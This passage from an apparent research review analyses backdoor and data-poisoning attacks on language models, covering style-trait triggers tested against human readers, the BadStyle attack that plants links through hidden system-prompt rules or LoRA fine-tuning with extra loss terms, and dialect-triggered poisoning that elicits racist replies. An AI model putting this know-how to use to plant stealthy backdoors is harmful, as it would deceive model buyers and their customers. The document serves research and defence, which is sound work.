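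The third source is a chat model's own suggestions. Given a few traits as examples, it proposes others, such as analogies or historical references.

You and Lowd tested four traits from each source on each of three data sets: SST-2, AG News and a collection of blog posts labelled by the author's age group. They attacked RoBERTa, using poisoned data equal to 5% of the clean data. In 33 of the 36 tests, the attack succeeded at least 83% of the time. The three failures all used LISA traits, two of them very vague: "The author is able to command information" (58.8% success) and "The author is making a simple observation" (41.7%). A language model can hardly add such a trait to every text in a way that a classifier could learn.

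Several of the successful traits describe content more than style, such as "The author is discussing their past experiences" and historical references. This could inflate the results on AG News, where the target label is "world" and two of the traits are political terminology that conveys conflict and poetic language that describes a conflict. A classifier with no backdoor may well label a sports story rewritten in either way as world news. You and Lowd didn't test the rewritten texts on an unpoisoned model, so their success rates of 96.5% and 99.4% for these two traits are weak evidence of the backdoor's effect.

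### The reading tests

The human study used SST-2 and compared five earlier attacks with five AttrBkd attacks based on traits derived from them. The earlier attacks were the inserted sentence, the syntactic pattern and three versions of LLMBkd, which rewrote text in a biblical style, as tweets or with no named style. Llama 3 wrote the texts for LLMBkd and AttrBkd. Seven students, all adult native speakers of English with no other connection to the project, were paid $18 an hour to do three tasks in order.

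They first labelled the sentiment of 220 reviews, 20 from each attack and 20 clean ones, as positive, negative or unclear. Next, they compared 20 clean reviews with ten altered versions of each, giving one rating from 1 to 5 for similarity of meaning and another for similarity of grammar and style. Finally, they looked at pages of 20 reviews, ten poisoned (one from each attack) and ten clean, and picked the ones that stood out. Each attack contributed 20 poisoned reviews to this last task.

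The earlier tasks partly served as training, and the students also did a practice round with explanations, so they knew far better what to look for than someone who happens to be checking a data set.

You and Lowd summarise the last task with the attack invisibility rate:

invisibility rate = poisoned texts missed / all poisoned texts

Each reader's judgement counts separately, so with 20 texts and seven readers, each attack gets 140 judgements. A rate of 45% means that readers missed the poison 63 times. An attack is fully hidden once readers flag its texts no more often than clean ones. That happens at a rate below 100%, because readers also flag some clean reviews.

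### What a quieter trigger costs

The table compares each earlier attack with the trait derived from it, at 5% poison. All figures are percentages.

| Earlier attack | Derived trait | Success: earlier attack | Success: trait | Invisibility: earlier attack | Invisibility: trait |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted sentence | Emphasis on 3D technology | 95.7 | 72.0 | 22.1 | 72.1 |
| Syntactic pattern | Short, choppy sentences | 80.6 | 99.8 | 37.9 | 64.3 |
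| LLMBkd, Bible | Old-fashioned diction | 99.6 | 99.7 | 36.4 | 45.0 |
| LLMBkd, tweets | Informal language and internet slang | 95.9 | 97.3 | 54.3 | 64.3 |
| LLMBkd, no named style | Conversational, engaging tone | 10.9 | 83.3 | 93.6 | 76.4 |

Only four of the earlier attacks work, and they are also the only four that readers often notice. Readers flagged plain rewriting just 9 times out of 140, but it succeeded on only 10.9% of the test reviews. An unpoisoned RoBERTa already gets 7% of ordinary SST-2 reviews wrong, so plain rewriting may create almost no backdoor.

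This attack nearly failed, whereas BGMAttack succeeded about 90% of the time on the same data set using a chatbot's ordinary paraphrases. Without BGMAttack's wrong labels and probable formatting differences, Llama 3's default style was too weak a signal for RoBERTa to learn at a 5% poisoning rate.

The readers said almost nothing about plain rewriting, even though Llama 3 wrote eight of the ten poisoned reviews on each page and they could have learned to recognise its prose. Evidently they didn't, so in the other attacks they mostly noticed the requested style.

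Asking Llama 3 for a conversational, engaging tone raised the success rate from 10.9% to 83.3%. The effect is surprisingly large because a chat model had already detected the same tone in the plain rewrites. Llama 3 sounds conversational some of the time anyway, but the explicit request probably helped by putting the trait into nearly every poisoned review. But readers also noticed these texts more often.

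Using a single trait therefore improves the tradeoff between attack success and stealth but doesn't remove it. Old-fashioned diction, the trait readers spotted most often, succeeded 99.7% of the time, while the two traits they missed most often had the lowest success rates. Short, choppy sentences did best overall. SST-2 reviews are mostly single sentences or fragments, so a classifier could probably recognise this trait just by counting full stops, which most readers wouldn't think to do.

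#### How much of the gain comes from using one trait

You and Lowd report that AttrBkd raised invisibility by 15.6 points on average. Most of that gain comes from the first two rows of the table, where the attacks being compared differ in more than their triggers. The inserted sentence interrupts a review at a random place, and the syntactic attack uses an older paraphrasing system that turned the "harmless diversion" review into "If it's routine, it's not there." Any fluent rewrite by Llama 3 would look better than either.

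The biblical and tweet rows give the fairest test of replacing a register with a trait, because Llama 3 wrote both versions. There the gains are 8.6 and 10 points, or 12 and 14 more misses out of 140. If the judgements were independent, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the biblical one about one time in seven. They aren't independent, because a sentence that one reader finds odd will often seem odd to the others, so the uncertainty is probably greater. The improvement is plausible and appears in both comparisons, but the evidence for it is weak.

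The gain in success for tweets is either 1.4 or 9.1 points, depending on which of the two published figures for the full tweet style is right.

The trait derived from the inserted sentence is an exception in another way, because it is a topic. The sentence was "I watch this 3D movie", and the chat model that described the poisoned reviews picked out the 3D technology. Readers accepted remarks about 3D much more readily than the stray sentence, but the attack's success rate fell from 95.7% to 72.0%. Remarks about a topic can vary in wording, so the poisoned reviews no longer share an identical sentence. The original attack may also have benefited from its many mislabelled reviews.

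The new attack did well on label accuracy. For four of the five traits, every review in the sample had the intended sentiment, and for old-fashioned diction 93.3% did, about the same as for clean reviews. The sample included negative rewrites of the kind used to test the backdoor, so it also provides some evidence that negative reviews stay negative after restyling.

A separate experiment confirms that inserted sentences are conspicuous. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) gave 34 students five texts at a time, one of which contained a trigger, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. For one backdoor triggered by a sentence, 97.1% of the students picked the right text. After the researchers reworded the trigger to suit its surroundings, 44.1% did. The students did worse than chance when the trigger was a topic. They saw only one set of five texts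 for each backdoor, so the exact percentages depend heavily on which texts the researchers chose.

### Why automatic scores disagreed with the readers

You and Lowd also scored 2,000 pairs of original and altered texts for each attack. The table shows three of the measures for five attacks, with the attacks ordered by how often readers missed them.

| Attack | Invisibility (%) | Embedding similarity | ParaScore | Change in perplexity |
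|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inserted sentence | 22.1 | 0.818 | 0.939 | −123.2 |
| LLMBkd, Bible | 36.4 | 0.577 | 0.883 | −270.7 |
| Internet slang | 64.3 | 0.639 | 0.906 | −142.8 |
| Emphasis on 3D technology | 72.1 | 0.560 | 0.898 | −306.7 |
| LLMBkd, no named style | 93.6 | 0.647 | 0.913 | −266.9 |

The inserted sentence was the easiest to spot, yet it had the highest embedding similarity and ParaScore of all ten attacks. Both measures compare an altered text with the original. Embedding similarity converts the two texts into lists of numbers that represent their meaning and measures the angle between the lists. Adding five words to a review leaves the rest of it unchanged, so the angle stays small even if the result is clumsy.

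ParaScore is a measure of paraphrase quality from Shen, Liu and colleagues (2022), in *On the Evaluation Metrics for Paraphrase Generation*. For an original X and a paraphrase C, the version used here is

ParaScore = Sim(X, C) + ω · DS(X, C)

where Sim measures how similar the two are in meaning and ω is a weight. DS rewards different wording. It is −1 for an exact copy, rises as the wording changes and stops at 0.35 once the edit distance, scaled from 0 to 1, reaches 0.35. The score suits its purpose, which is to find paraphrases that say the same thing in other words. But nothing in the formula depends on whether the paraphrase would look odd among other film reviews.

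Someone checking a training set doesn't have the original reviews and can only compare each review with the others in the set. A biblical paraphrase therefore looks strange even if it keeps every detail, while a rewrite that loses half the content can pass as an ordinary review of another film.

This version of ParaScore is only moderately reliable even as a measure of paraphrase quality. Shen, Liu and colleagues report that its scores correlate with human ratings at 0.492 on English tweets and 0.398 on Chinese questions. Readers gave the syntactic rewrites 2.10 out of 5 for keeping the meaning, the lowest rating of the ten attacks, but these rewrites have a ParaScore of 0.911, which is among the highest.

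Perplexity is misleading in a different way, because it dropped under every attack, even the one that inserts a stray sentence into a review, as if every attack had made the text more natural. Many SST-2 reviews are fragments to which GPT-2 assigns low probability, so adding a few common words probably lowers the average. Reviews in a biblical style had lower (better) perplexity than reviews with internet slang. A model trained on a wide range of text can easily predict stock phrases like "it came to pass", and perplexity doesn't measure how rare they are in film reviews.

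The scores still have some use. Ranking all ten attacks by ParaScore and by invisibility gives a correlation of only 0.09, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relation. Among the eight attacks that Llama 3 wrote, the correlation is about 0.7. Eight attacks are too few to be sure, but ParaScore may be able to compare texts by one writer even though it can't compare an insertion with a paraphrase. For perplexity, the correlation across all ten attacks is about 0.5.

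Researchers still use such scores in place of readers. *Trigger Where It Hurts* (2025) defines stealth as the average of two terms, reduced perplexity under GPT-2 and embedding similarity. By that definition, a fluent sentence inserted into a choppy review could count as fairly stealthy. In *AutoBackdoor* (2025), GPT-4 rates how suspicious an instruction looks on a scale of 1 to 5. This is closer to what a reader does, because GPT-4 is given only the altered text. But the criteria mainly suit inserted triggers, since they cover odd strings, off-topic phrases and whether the trigger is in a natural place. A style has no single place in the text, and it may look odd only beside texts written in other styles.

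### Why readers in 2021 missed biblical poison

In 2021, Qi and colleagues' annotators missed 90% of the biblical reviews, while You and Lowd's later readers missed 36.4%. The difference can't be due to general carelessness among the 2021 annotators, because they were better than the later readers at spotting an inserted sentence that was nearly the same in both studies.

The texts partly explain the difference. STRAP wrote the 2021 reviews, some of which had hardly any biblical features, while Llama 3's were unmistakably biblical. The 2021 annotators were also looking for signs of machine distortion, whereas You and Lowd asked which reviews stood out, so archaic language was itself a reason to flag one. You and Lowd's readers had already seen many poisoned reviews in earlier tasks, and half the reviews on each page were poisoned, compared with a fifth in 2021.

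Nobody has separated these effects, because You and Lowd didn't show their readers any of STRAP's biblical reviews. The way votes were counted also matters a little, because the 2021 figure is based on the majority of three annotators and the later one on individual judgements. The two studies do show that an invisibility rate depends on the task and the texts as much as on the style.

### How a real inspection would differ

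On You and Lowd's pages, each attack appeared only once. In a real training set, the attacker would repeat one trait hundreds of times. Poisoning SST-2 at 5%, for example, takes 346 reviews, or about one in 21 of the enlarged set. A reader who sees the tenth archaic review may start to suspect a pattern. But a reader who hasn't been warned, and who sees mostly harmless reviews, may not look very hard.

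Suppose one reader goes through the whole set and deletes whatever looks odd. At the detection rate for old-fashioned diction, about 156 of the 346 poisoned reviews would remain, equal to 2.2% of the clean data. That could still be enough for the attack to work, because AttrBkd often succeeded more than 90% of the time with 1% poison from Llama 3. However, the remaining reviews might have a weaker style and so affect the network less. Deleting suspicious texts one by one is less effective than spotting the pattern and searching for the rest.

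The study doesn't show how well people would do with other kinds of text. Its readers were seven students at one university, and they saw only film reviews of about 19 words. Two or three choppy sentences easily pass as normal in a review that short, but a whole page of them might not. Exclusions also reduced the samples for the sentiment task below the planned 20. For example, the 93.3% for old-fashioned diction is consistent with 14 out of 15.

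The results could also differ for other rewriting models. You and Lowd found that GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Mixtral generally applied the traits more gently than Llama 3 and might need more poisoned data to be highly effective. These models' rewrites may be harder to notice, but the readers saw only Llama 3's.

Readers overlook a conversational tone or internet slang because honest reviewers write that way too, so honest reviews could also set off the backdoor. The invisibility rate doesn't measure this drawback. On SST-2, You and Lowd report clean accuracy without defences for only one trait, old-fashioned diction. It was no lower than an unpoisoned model's, but hardly any genuine reviews have that trait. You and Lowd didn't measure how often ordinary reviews that are chatty or full of slang activate the backdoor.

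## Style triggers in models that generate text

Most of the attacks so far make a classifier choose the wrong label. Wei and colleagues' attack, BadStyle, makes an assistant add the attacker's text to an otherwise normal answer. The model's supplier plants the backdoor without knowing who will use the model or for what. If a firm uses the model to draft replies to support tickets, the attacker only has to send a ticket in the trigger style to get a link into the reply. An employee may pass the reply on without checking the link, or the firm may store the reply in a knowledge base that the assistant uses to answer other customers.

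A planted link makes the backdoor's effect much easier to identify. A classifier might label a restyled complaint "positive" by ordinary mistake, but an unpoisoned model has practically no chance of producing the attacker's particular link. The success rate without poisoning is therefore about zero, and rewrites that change a text's meaning can't inflate it.

Wei and colleagues tested six styles: biblical, poetic, Shakespearean, informal, legal and one they call Structure, which presumably concerns sentence form more than vocabulary. They used LLaMA-3.1 to restyle the texts. In a comparison on 200 news items, with GPT-3.5 as the victim model, LLaMA-3.1's biblical, poetic and Shakespearean rewrites triggered the backdoor much more often than STRAP's did and had lower perplexity.

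### A hidden prompt or retrained weights

The supplier can plant the backdoor in two ways. The first is to hide a rule in the system prompt, with a few examples of normal and triggered answers. This needs no training or other change to the model's parameters, but the supplier has to control the system prompt, and anyone who reads it will find the rule in plain English. The method also makes ordinary answers slightly worse. On support tickets, their similarity to reference answers fell by about 8 to 13% on average, depending on the model.

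The second way is low-rank adaptation, a cheap form of fine-tuning. It freezes each of the model's large weight matrices W and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product is added to it:

new weights = W + BA

If W has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it contains 16.8 million numbers. If B has 16 columns and A has 16 rows, they contain about 131,000 numbers in total, less than 1% as many. The supplier can merge the product BA into W before releasing the model, so the buyer has no rule to read.

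Wei and colleagues tested both methods on support tickets with only one model, Microsoft's 14-billion-parameter Phi-4. Averaged over the six styles, the hidden prompt succeeded 32% of the time and fine-tuning succeeded 93% of the time. But the fine-tuned model also added the link to 8.7% of ordinary tickets, compared with 1.8% for the hidden prompt.

### Why a short link is hard to teach

Those fine-tuning results depend on a modified loss. Wei and colleagues first tried the ordinary loss, which weights every token of the answer equally. If a normal answer has 190 tokens and the link adds 10, the link makes up only 5% of the tokens. The link is always the same, so once the model has begun writing it, it can complete the rest from memory without attending to style. Style matters mainly at the point where the model either stops or goes on to write the link.

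A rough calculation shows how little the model gains by learning the style. Suppose a fifth of the training examples contain the link and the model ignores style altogether. The best it can do at the end of each answer is to give the link a probability of 0.2. Its average loss at that point, in natural logarithms, is

−0.2 log 0.2 − 0.8 log 0.8 ≈ 0.50

Learning the style perfectly would reduce this loss to zero. Averaged over a 200-token answer, that is a reduction of 0.0025 per token, which the model could easily match by predicting the rest of the answer slightly better.

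A model whose probability of adding the link stays at 0.2 would never add it if it always wrote the most probable continuation. LLaMA-3.1 behaved much like this after ordinary fine-tuning. It added the link in response to 2.0% of instructions in legal style and 1.0% of ordinary ones. For Structure, the rates were 1.5% and 0.5%.

Other experiments give the explanation some support. For one attack in *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) trained a speech recognition model to reverse the meaning of whatever a particular person said. Since this usually changed only one or two tokens of the transcript, they gave those tokens 50 times the normal weight. In *When Emotion Becomes Trigger*, Liu, Li and colleagues (2026) instead replaced the whole answer with the attacker's text, using emotional tone as the trigger. With 1% of the data poisoned, ordinary fine-tuning succeeded more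 than 99% of the time on four models.

The length of the planted text can't be the only cause, though. In Wei and colleagues' experiment, the ordinary loss alone taught LLaMA-3.1 to add the same link after the rare word "cf" 98.5% of the time. In Liu and colleagues' experiment, a different rare word succeeded at most 1% of the time, even though the target was a whole answer. A weak training signal probably hurts the attack most when the model also has trouble recognizing the trigger, as some models do with styles.

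### The two added loss terms

BadStyle adds two terms to the ordinary loss. The first raises the probability of the planted text on triggered inputs. If the planted text consists of the tokens t₁ to t_L, this term is the average over them of

−log P(tⱼ | triggered input, normal answer, earlier planted tokens)

Because the average covers only the planted text, a long answer no longer dilutes it.

The second term lowers the probability of the same text on clean inputs. It is the average of

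−log(1 − P(tⱼ | clean input, normal answer, earlier planted tokens))

The penalty is 2.3 if the model gives a planted token a probability of 0.9 after an ordinary question, but only 0.01 if the probability is 0.01. Without this penalty, the model could lower the first loss term by making the link likely after every answer, and only the diluted ordinary loss would discourage that.

The full objective is

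L = L_ordinary + λ₁ L_raise + λ₂ L_lower

where λ₁ and λ₂ set the weight of each term. StyleBkd's extra loss had made little difference to BERT, probably because a classifier's whole output is the label and there is no long answer to compete with it.

The table shows the success rate (%) on 200 Alpaca test instructions, first with the ordinary loss and then with both terms added.

| Style | Mistral | LLaMA-3.1 | Phi-4 | DeepSeek-14B |
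|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bible | 91.5 → 94.5 | 50.5 → 96.0 | 69.0 → 96.5 | 92.5 → 93.0 |
| Poetry | 92.0 → 96.5 | 10.5 → 73.5 | 87.5 → 97.0 | 84.5 → 92.5 |
| Shakespeare | 81.5 → 96.5 | 11.0 → 94.0 | 74.5 → 96.0 | 76.0 → 95.0 |
| Informal | 59.0 → 85.5 | 8.0 → 90.5 | 69.0 → 73.0 | 65.0 → 82.5 |
| Legal | 58.0 → 99.5 | 2.0 → 63.0 | 64.0 → 99.0 | 70.5 → 82.5 |
| Structure | 86.5 → 99.5 | 1.5 → 94.0 | 64.5 → 90.0 | 77.5 → 97.0 |

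The success rate rose in all 24 cases, by about 30 points on average. Much of this came from LLaMA-3.1, which gained 71 points on average, compared with 17 for the other three models. It's unclear why LLaMA-3.1 learned so little from the ordinary loss, especially since it had written the restyled texts itself.

The added terms sometimes made the backdoor less precise. On LLaMA-3.1, the false activation rate rose from 1.5% to 7.5% for Shakespeare and from 1.0% to 13.0% for Legal. But on DeepSeek-14B, the rate fell for five of the six styles, with Informal dropping from 13.5% to 3.5%.

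The figures in the table may also partly reflect luck. Wei and colleagues later repeated the fine-tuning ten times for each model and style, apparently with the same settings. Success averaged 82.5% over the 24 combinations, compared with 90.7% in the table. Biblical style on LLaMA-3.1 averaged 68.4% instead of 96.0%, and informal style 49.3% instead of 90.5%. Shakespeare and Structure held up much better, at 89.7% and 92.5%. So the added terms help, but on some models a supplier might have to train several times and keep the best result.

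A supplier can change the training loss, but an attacker who only contributes training data has to work with the ordinary one. With the ordinary loss, results range from 92.5% for biblical style on DeepSeek-14B to 1.5% for Structure on LLaMA-3.1.

### Support tickets the models had not seen

Wei and colleagues also tested these backdoors on the 200 support tickets, to imitate a supplier who doesn't know how the buyer will use the model. Each cell shows the success rate on restyled tickets, followed by the false activation rate on ordinary ones, both in per cent.

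| Style | Mistral | LLaMA-3.1 | Phi-4 | DeepSeek-14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bible | 100 / 1.0 | 100 / 2.5 | 97.0 / 1.5 | 99.0 / 1.5 |
| Shakespeare | 98.5 / 1.0 | 97.5 / 3.5 | 94.0 / 0.5 | 98.0 / 0.5 |
| Informal | 92.0 / 3.0 | 90.5 / 9.5 | 81.5 / 9.5 | 87.0 / 2.0 |
| Poetry | 100 / 3.0 | 100 / 5.5 | 99.0 / 17.0 | 93.5 / 9.5 |
| Structure | 100 / 3.5 | 97.5 / 2.5 | 86.5 / 10.5 | 95.0 / 36.5 |
| Legal | 88.0 / 11.0 | 90.0 / 73.5 | 97.5 / 13.0 | 94.5 / 16.5 |

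The backdoors carried over to the new kind of text, since every style succeeded at least 81.5% of the time on every model. The styles differed much more in how often they misfired. The biblical and Shakespearean backdoors misfired on at most 3.5% of ordinary tickets. The legal one misfired on at least 11%, and on LLaMA-3.1 it added the link to almost three quarters of ordinary tickets.

The likely reason is that, as in the misfires with ChatGPT's paraphrases, general formality was enough to separate the legal rewrites from Alpaca's plain instructions. Further Alpaca instructions are also plain, so the legal backdoor misfired on only 0.5% of them in Mistral and Phi-4. But a customer who asks for a refund under the terms of a service agreement may also write formally, which could trigger the backdoor.

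The models may have learned an equally loose rule for biblical English, such as responding to any archaic language. Such a rule would rarely cause false activations on support tickets, because customers don't write "thou" or "it came to pass". The low false activation rate may therefore be due as much to the choice of tickets as to the models' ability to recognize biblical style. Poetry did worse than the other two literary styles, perhaps because much of it lacks words as distinctive as "hath".

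Many customers write informally, yet informal style does not fit the pattern of everyday styles misfiring, possibly because these tickets are mostly in business English. If so, the same backdoor could misfire more often in a chat window. The result also depends on the model. Structure misfired on 36.5% of tickets in DeepSeek-14B but 2.5% in LLaMA-3.1, so two models trained towards the same trigger can learn quite different rules.

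The resemblance between tickets and legal prose probably doesn't fully explain LLaMA-3.1's 73.5% misfire rate on tickets. Its backdoor triggered by an inserted sentence also misfired often, both on tickets and on 19.5% of ordinary Alpaca instructions. The added loss terms may have made this model too likely to write the link in general.

Training on near misses, which are inputs that resemble the trigger but get a normal answer, can make the rule narrower. For triggers based on meaning, *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) built test backdoors with as many near misses as triggered examples. BadStyle's second loss term can't replace near misses, because it lowers the link's probability only on the clean examples in the training set, and those contain hardly any business letters. *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2023), which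 used combinations of inserted words, reports that near misses were crucial for preventing false activations but could lower the success rate.

### Hidden prompts work better on more capable models

With a hidden prompt, the model has to recognise the style from what it already knows. The table shows the results for the same 200 tickets, again with the success rate first and the false activation rate second.

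| Trigger | Phi-4 | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bible | 31.5 / 0.0 | 89.5 / 7.0 | 90.0 / 0.0 |
| Poetry | 30.5 / 3.0 | 69.0 / 17.0 | 91.5 / 0.0 |
| Shakespeare | 23.0 / 1.0 | 3.0 / 2.0 | 88.5 / 0.0 |
| Informal | 29.5 / 6.0 | 73.0 / 4.5 | 59.5 / 0.0 |
| Legal | 35.5 / 0.5 | 85.0 / 26.5 | 83.5 / 0.0 |
| Structure | 41.0 / 0.5 | 94.5 / 10.5 | 88.0 / 0.0 |
| Rare word | 36.5 / 2.5 | 43.5 / 2.0 | 90.0 / 0.0 |
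| Inserted sentence | 33.5 / 0.0 | 85.0 / 0.0 | 90.0 / 0.0 |

The average success rate for the six styles was 32% on Phi-4, 69% on GPT-3.5 and 84% on GPT-4. Wei and colleagues conclude that the attack benefits from a model's ability to understand text. But a model also has to follow the hidden rule, and the last two rows suggest that this was Phi-4's main difficulty. It added the link to only 36.5% of tickets containing "cf", even though a model can detect that trigger without recognizing style.

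GPT-3.5's 3.0% score with Shakespearean English doesn't look like a failure to recognize the style either. When Wei and colleagues used hidden prompts to make models misclassify news stories, Shakespearean English succeeded 98.95% of the time on average across seven models, including GPT-3.5, so no single model can have scored below 92.6%. Something about adding a link to a ticket must have caused the low score, but Wei and colleagues don't explain it.

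The false activations are better evidence of how well models recognise style. When the trigger was legal style, GPT-3.5 added the link to 26.5% of ordinary tickets, more than for any other style, so it too seems to have confused business prose with legal prose. GPT-4 added the link to none of the 200 ordinary tickets but to 83.5% of the legal ones. A model can evidently tell the two registers apart, and the fine-tuned models' trouble with them probably came from what their training rewarded.

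*Looking for the Inner Music* (2025) tested how well language models recognize style by having them identify the author and genre of 20- to 50-word passages from novels. Larger models generally did better, though each extra parameter helped less as the models grew. The best model, with 8 billion parameters, identified authors about 6.5 times as often as chance even in passages from novels it hadn't been trained on.

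Hidden prompts with ordinary inserted triggers show a similar pattern, which again suggests that instruction following is part of the explanation. *BadChain* (2024) planted a false step in worked examples of reasoning, and the attack succeeded 97.0% of the time on GPT-4 and 76.6% on the weaker Llama 2.

The trend is much less regular among the open models. In sorting encyclopedia entries into 14 categories, the biblical trigger succeeded 91.7% of the time on the 8-billion-parameter LLaMA-3.1 but only 52.4% on Phi-4. The cleanest comparison is between two sizes of the same DeepSeek model, where going from 14 to 32 billion parameters raised the success rate for legal style from 43.7% to 75.4% but barely changed the rate for biblical style, from 71.9% to 70.4%.

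Greater capability does not necessarily make a backdoor easier to plant by fine-tuning. In *Composite Backdoor Attacks Against Large Language Models*, a reliable backdoor required poisoning 3% of the fine-tuning data for the 7-billion-parameter version of LLaMA, at least 5% for the 13-billion version and 10% for the 30-billion version. That result is from 2023 and concerns inserted words rather than style, but it fits the fact that a hidden prompt relies on abilities the model already has, while fine-tuning has to change how the model responds.

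### Small tests and older models

With 200 test items, each false activation adds half a percentage point to the rate. Among the fine-tuned models, biblical style's worst false activation rate on the tickets was 2.5%, or five tickets, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 1 to 6%. Even where GPT-4 had no false activations, its true rate could be as high as about 1.5%. Large gaps, such as LLaMA-3.1's 73.5% for legal style against 2.5% for biblical, are far too big to be chance, but the ranking of biblical and Shakespearean style could be. The 5,000 ordinary queries per model in *Your LLM Agent Can Leak Your Data* allow a much finer measurement.

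The 20% poisoning rate is much higher than the 1% used in many attacks on classifiers, but this matters less for a supplier, who chooses all the training data. The training set had only 500 instructions, so 20% is about 100 poisoned examples. The number of poisoned examples may matter more than their share of the data. *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (2025) reports that 250 poisoned documents were enough to backdoor models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters, even though the larger models were trained on far more clean text. But those documents were used in the models' initial training and had a different kind of trigger, so the result doesn't show how many examples BadStyle needs.

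All seven of BadStyle's victim models date from January 2025 or earlier, and current models are far more capable. Nobody seems to have repeated the six-style experiment on newer models. *Inference-Time Backdoors via Chat Templates* (Fogel, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) shows that hidden instructions shipped with a model still work on some later models, including Qwen 3 and GPT-OSS. But the trigger in that paper is a fixed phrase, and a small program bundled with the model checks for it, so the model itself doesn't have to recognise the trigger.

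The closest test of a style trigger on a newer model is Liu and colleagues' attack on Qwen3 8B, which was released in April 2025. With 0.5% of the training data poisoned, the model gave the attacker's label to 99.95% of news stories rewritten in an emotional tone. However, this was a classification task, with no long answer to dilute the training signal.

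## Dialect and emotional tone as triggers

A support ticket written in dialect or in anger usually comes from a customer, unlike one in biblical English, which almost certainly comes from the attacker. Two experiments used everyday ways of writing as backdoor triggers. One used African American Vernacular English (AAVE), a variety of English with its own grammar that many African Americans speak, and the other used emotional tone.

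### Poisoning a model against a dialect

*Can Small-Scale Data Poisoning Exacerbate Dialect-Linked Biases in Large Language Models?*, from July 2025, describes an attack that trains chat models to answer African American Vernacular English (AAVE) with racist stereotypes. GPT-4o wrote both the AAVE prompts and the toxic replies, which drew on ten stereotypes such as "criminal" and "unintelligent or lazy". The researchers mixed these poisoned examples with ordinary ones from Dolly, a public dataset of about 15,000 instructions and answers, and fine-tuned several small models on the mixture using low-rank adaptation.

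Each model answered prompts in AAVE and translations of the same prompts into standard American English. The Detoxify classifier then scored the toxicity of the replies, apparently from 0 to 100. Each cell shows the score for AAVE prompts, followed by the score for standard English.

| Poisoned examples | Ordinary examples | Llama 3.2 1B | Llama 3.2 3B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4,000 | 0.6 / 0.3 | 5.3 / 0.8 | 1.0 / 0.4 |
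| 4 | about 4,000 | 1.0 / 0.0 | 1.8 / 1.7 | 5.5 / 1.1 |
| 40 | about 4,000 | 8.0 / 1.8 | 3.4 / 1.2 | 10.8 / 9.5 |
| 200 | about 4,000 | 23.8 / 11.5 | 35.1 / 4.5 | 14.5 / 4.9 |
| 50 | 15,000 | 1.0 / 0.6 | 16.6 / 0.4 | 10.1 / 4.3 |
| 100 | 15,000 | 4.4 / 0.6 | 1.5 / 0.5 | 12.2 / 6.3 |
| 200 | 15,000 | 66.1 / 7.4 | 2.4 / 1.8 | 20.0 / 0.5 |

A fourth model, Qwen2.5 1.5B, scored below 2.5 on AAVE prompts in every condition except the last. In that condition, it scored 24.1 on AAVE prompts and 1.9 on standard English prompts. It sometimes answered in Chinese, which lowered its scores.

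The poisoned models always scored higher on AAVE than on standard English in the table, but the gap varied erratically. With 200 poisoned examples among 15,000, the 1B Llama scored 66.1 and the 3B Llama only 2.4, less than half its score before poisoning. The paper concludes that the larger Llama is more vulnerable, yet it scored higher than the smaller one in only three of the six poisoned conditions. Mistral, the largest model, gave the most regular results, and its AAVE score rose with the number of poisoned examples in both series.

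Some of the irregularity may come from small samples. GPT-4o also checked the replies for stereotypes, and all the percentages published for Qwen and Mistral are even numbers, which suggests 50 replies per condition. If the toxicity scores are averages over equally few replies, one extremely toxic reply adds two points. The 3B model's score of 5.3 before poisoning could then come from three such replies, and many of the smaller differences in the table would be noise. A gap like 66.1 to 7.4 is too large to be explained by small samples.

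### What the controls can and can't rule out

The study measured toxicity before poisoning and used translated prompts to keep the topic constant across dialects, but it didn't train a model on the same toxic replies paired with standard English prompts. Two hundred racist replies might make a small model more toxic whatever the dialect of the prompt. In the 1B model with 200 poisoned examples among 4,000, the AAVE score rose about 40-fold and the standard English score about 38-fold, so the relative increase was nearly the same for both. The evidence for a dialect trigger is stronger where standard English scores stayed low, as in the 3B model trained with the same poisoned examples.

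The stereotype check is weaker evidence. GPT-4o found stereotypes in 34% of Qwen's replies to AAVE after four poisoned examples, and in 38 to 42% after 200. Since fifty times as many poisoned examples raised the rate so little, something other than the poisoning probably explains most of these judgements. It could be bias in the unpoisoned model or in the judge, but the published tables don't include results for unpoisoned models or for prompts in standard English. GPT-4o also saw the AAVE prompt beside each reply, so the dialect itself may have influenced its judgements.

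Detoxify has a similar problem. *A Comprehensive View of the Biases of Toxicity and Sentiment Analysis Methods* (2024) found that toxicity classifiers, including Detoxify's, can rate heavy users of AAVE as considerably more toxic than other people talking about nearly the same subject. In *How AI Fails*, Ghimire (2025) tested toxic-bert, Detoxify's predecessor, on 10,000 tweets in AAVE and 10,000 in standard English. The average toxicity scores were 0.28 and 0.15 respectively, though the tweets weren't matched for content and some may really have been toxic.

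This matters if a poisoned model answers AAVE in AAVE, because the classifier may then penalise the dialect of the reply. Human raters can help check this. In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models* (2021), automatic toxicity scores were much higher for text a model wrote after AAVE prompts, but people found similar levels of toxicity in both dialects. A bias that doubles the score could explain several of the gaps in the table, though not the largest.

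The paper also reports that unpoisoned models refused requests for racist content, while the poisoned ones complied and used slurs that were absent from the poisoned data. It interprets this as the dialect acting as a "jailbreak", a way around a model's safety training. But fine-tuning alone can weaken refusals, as the paper acknowledges in its review of earlier work. Without the poisoned models' replies to the same requests in standard English, these results don't show that the dialect was responsible.

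### How models treat the dialect without poisoning

Language models were biased against AAVE long before anyone tried to plant such a bias. *Dialect prejudice predicts AI decisions about people's character, employability, and criminality* (2024) reported that the models of the time matched AAVE speakers with less prestigious jobs. In a hypothetical murder case, the models chose the death penalty more often when the defendant's statement was in AAVE.

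More recent tests show the same tendency. *Side-by-side Comparison Amplifies Dialect Bias in Language Models* (Kondapally, Smerdon and colleagues, 2026) used 2,019 real AAVE tweets, each paired with a standard English version with the same intent. Llama 3.1 8B, DeepSeek-V3 and a small GPT-4 model rated the tweets on twelve traits. When the models rated each tweet separately, they judged the AAVE versions less articulate by 0.59 to 0.69 standard deviations of the difference within pairs, a moderate effect. The difference in determination was negligible. DeepSeek-V3's bias grew by about half on average when it was given the two versions side by side.

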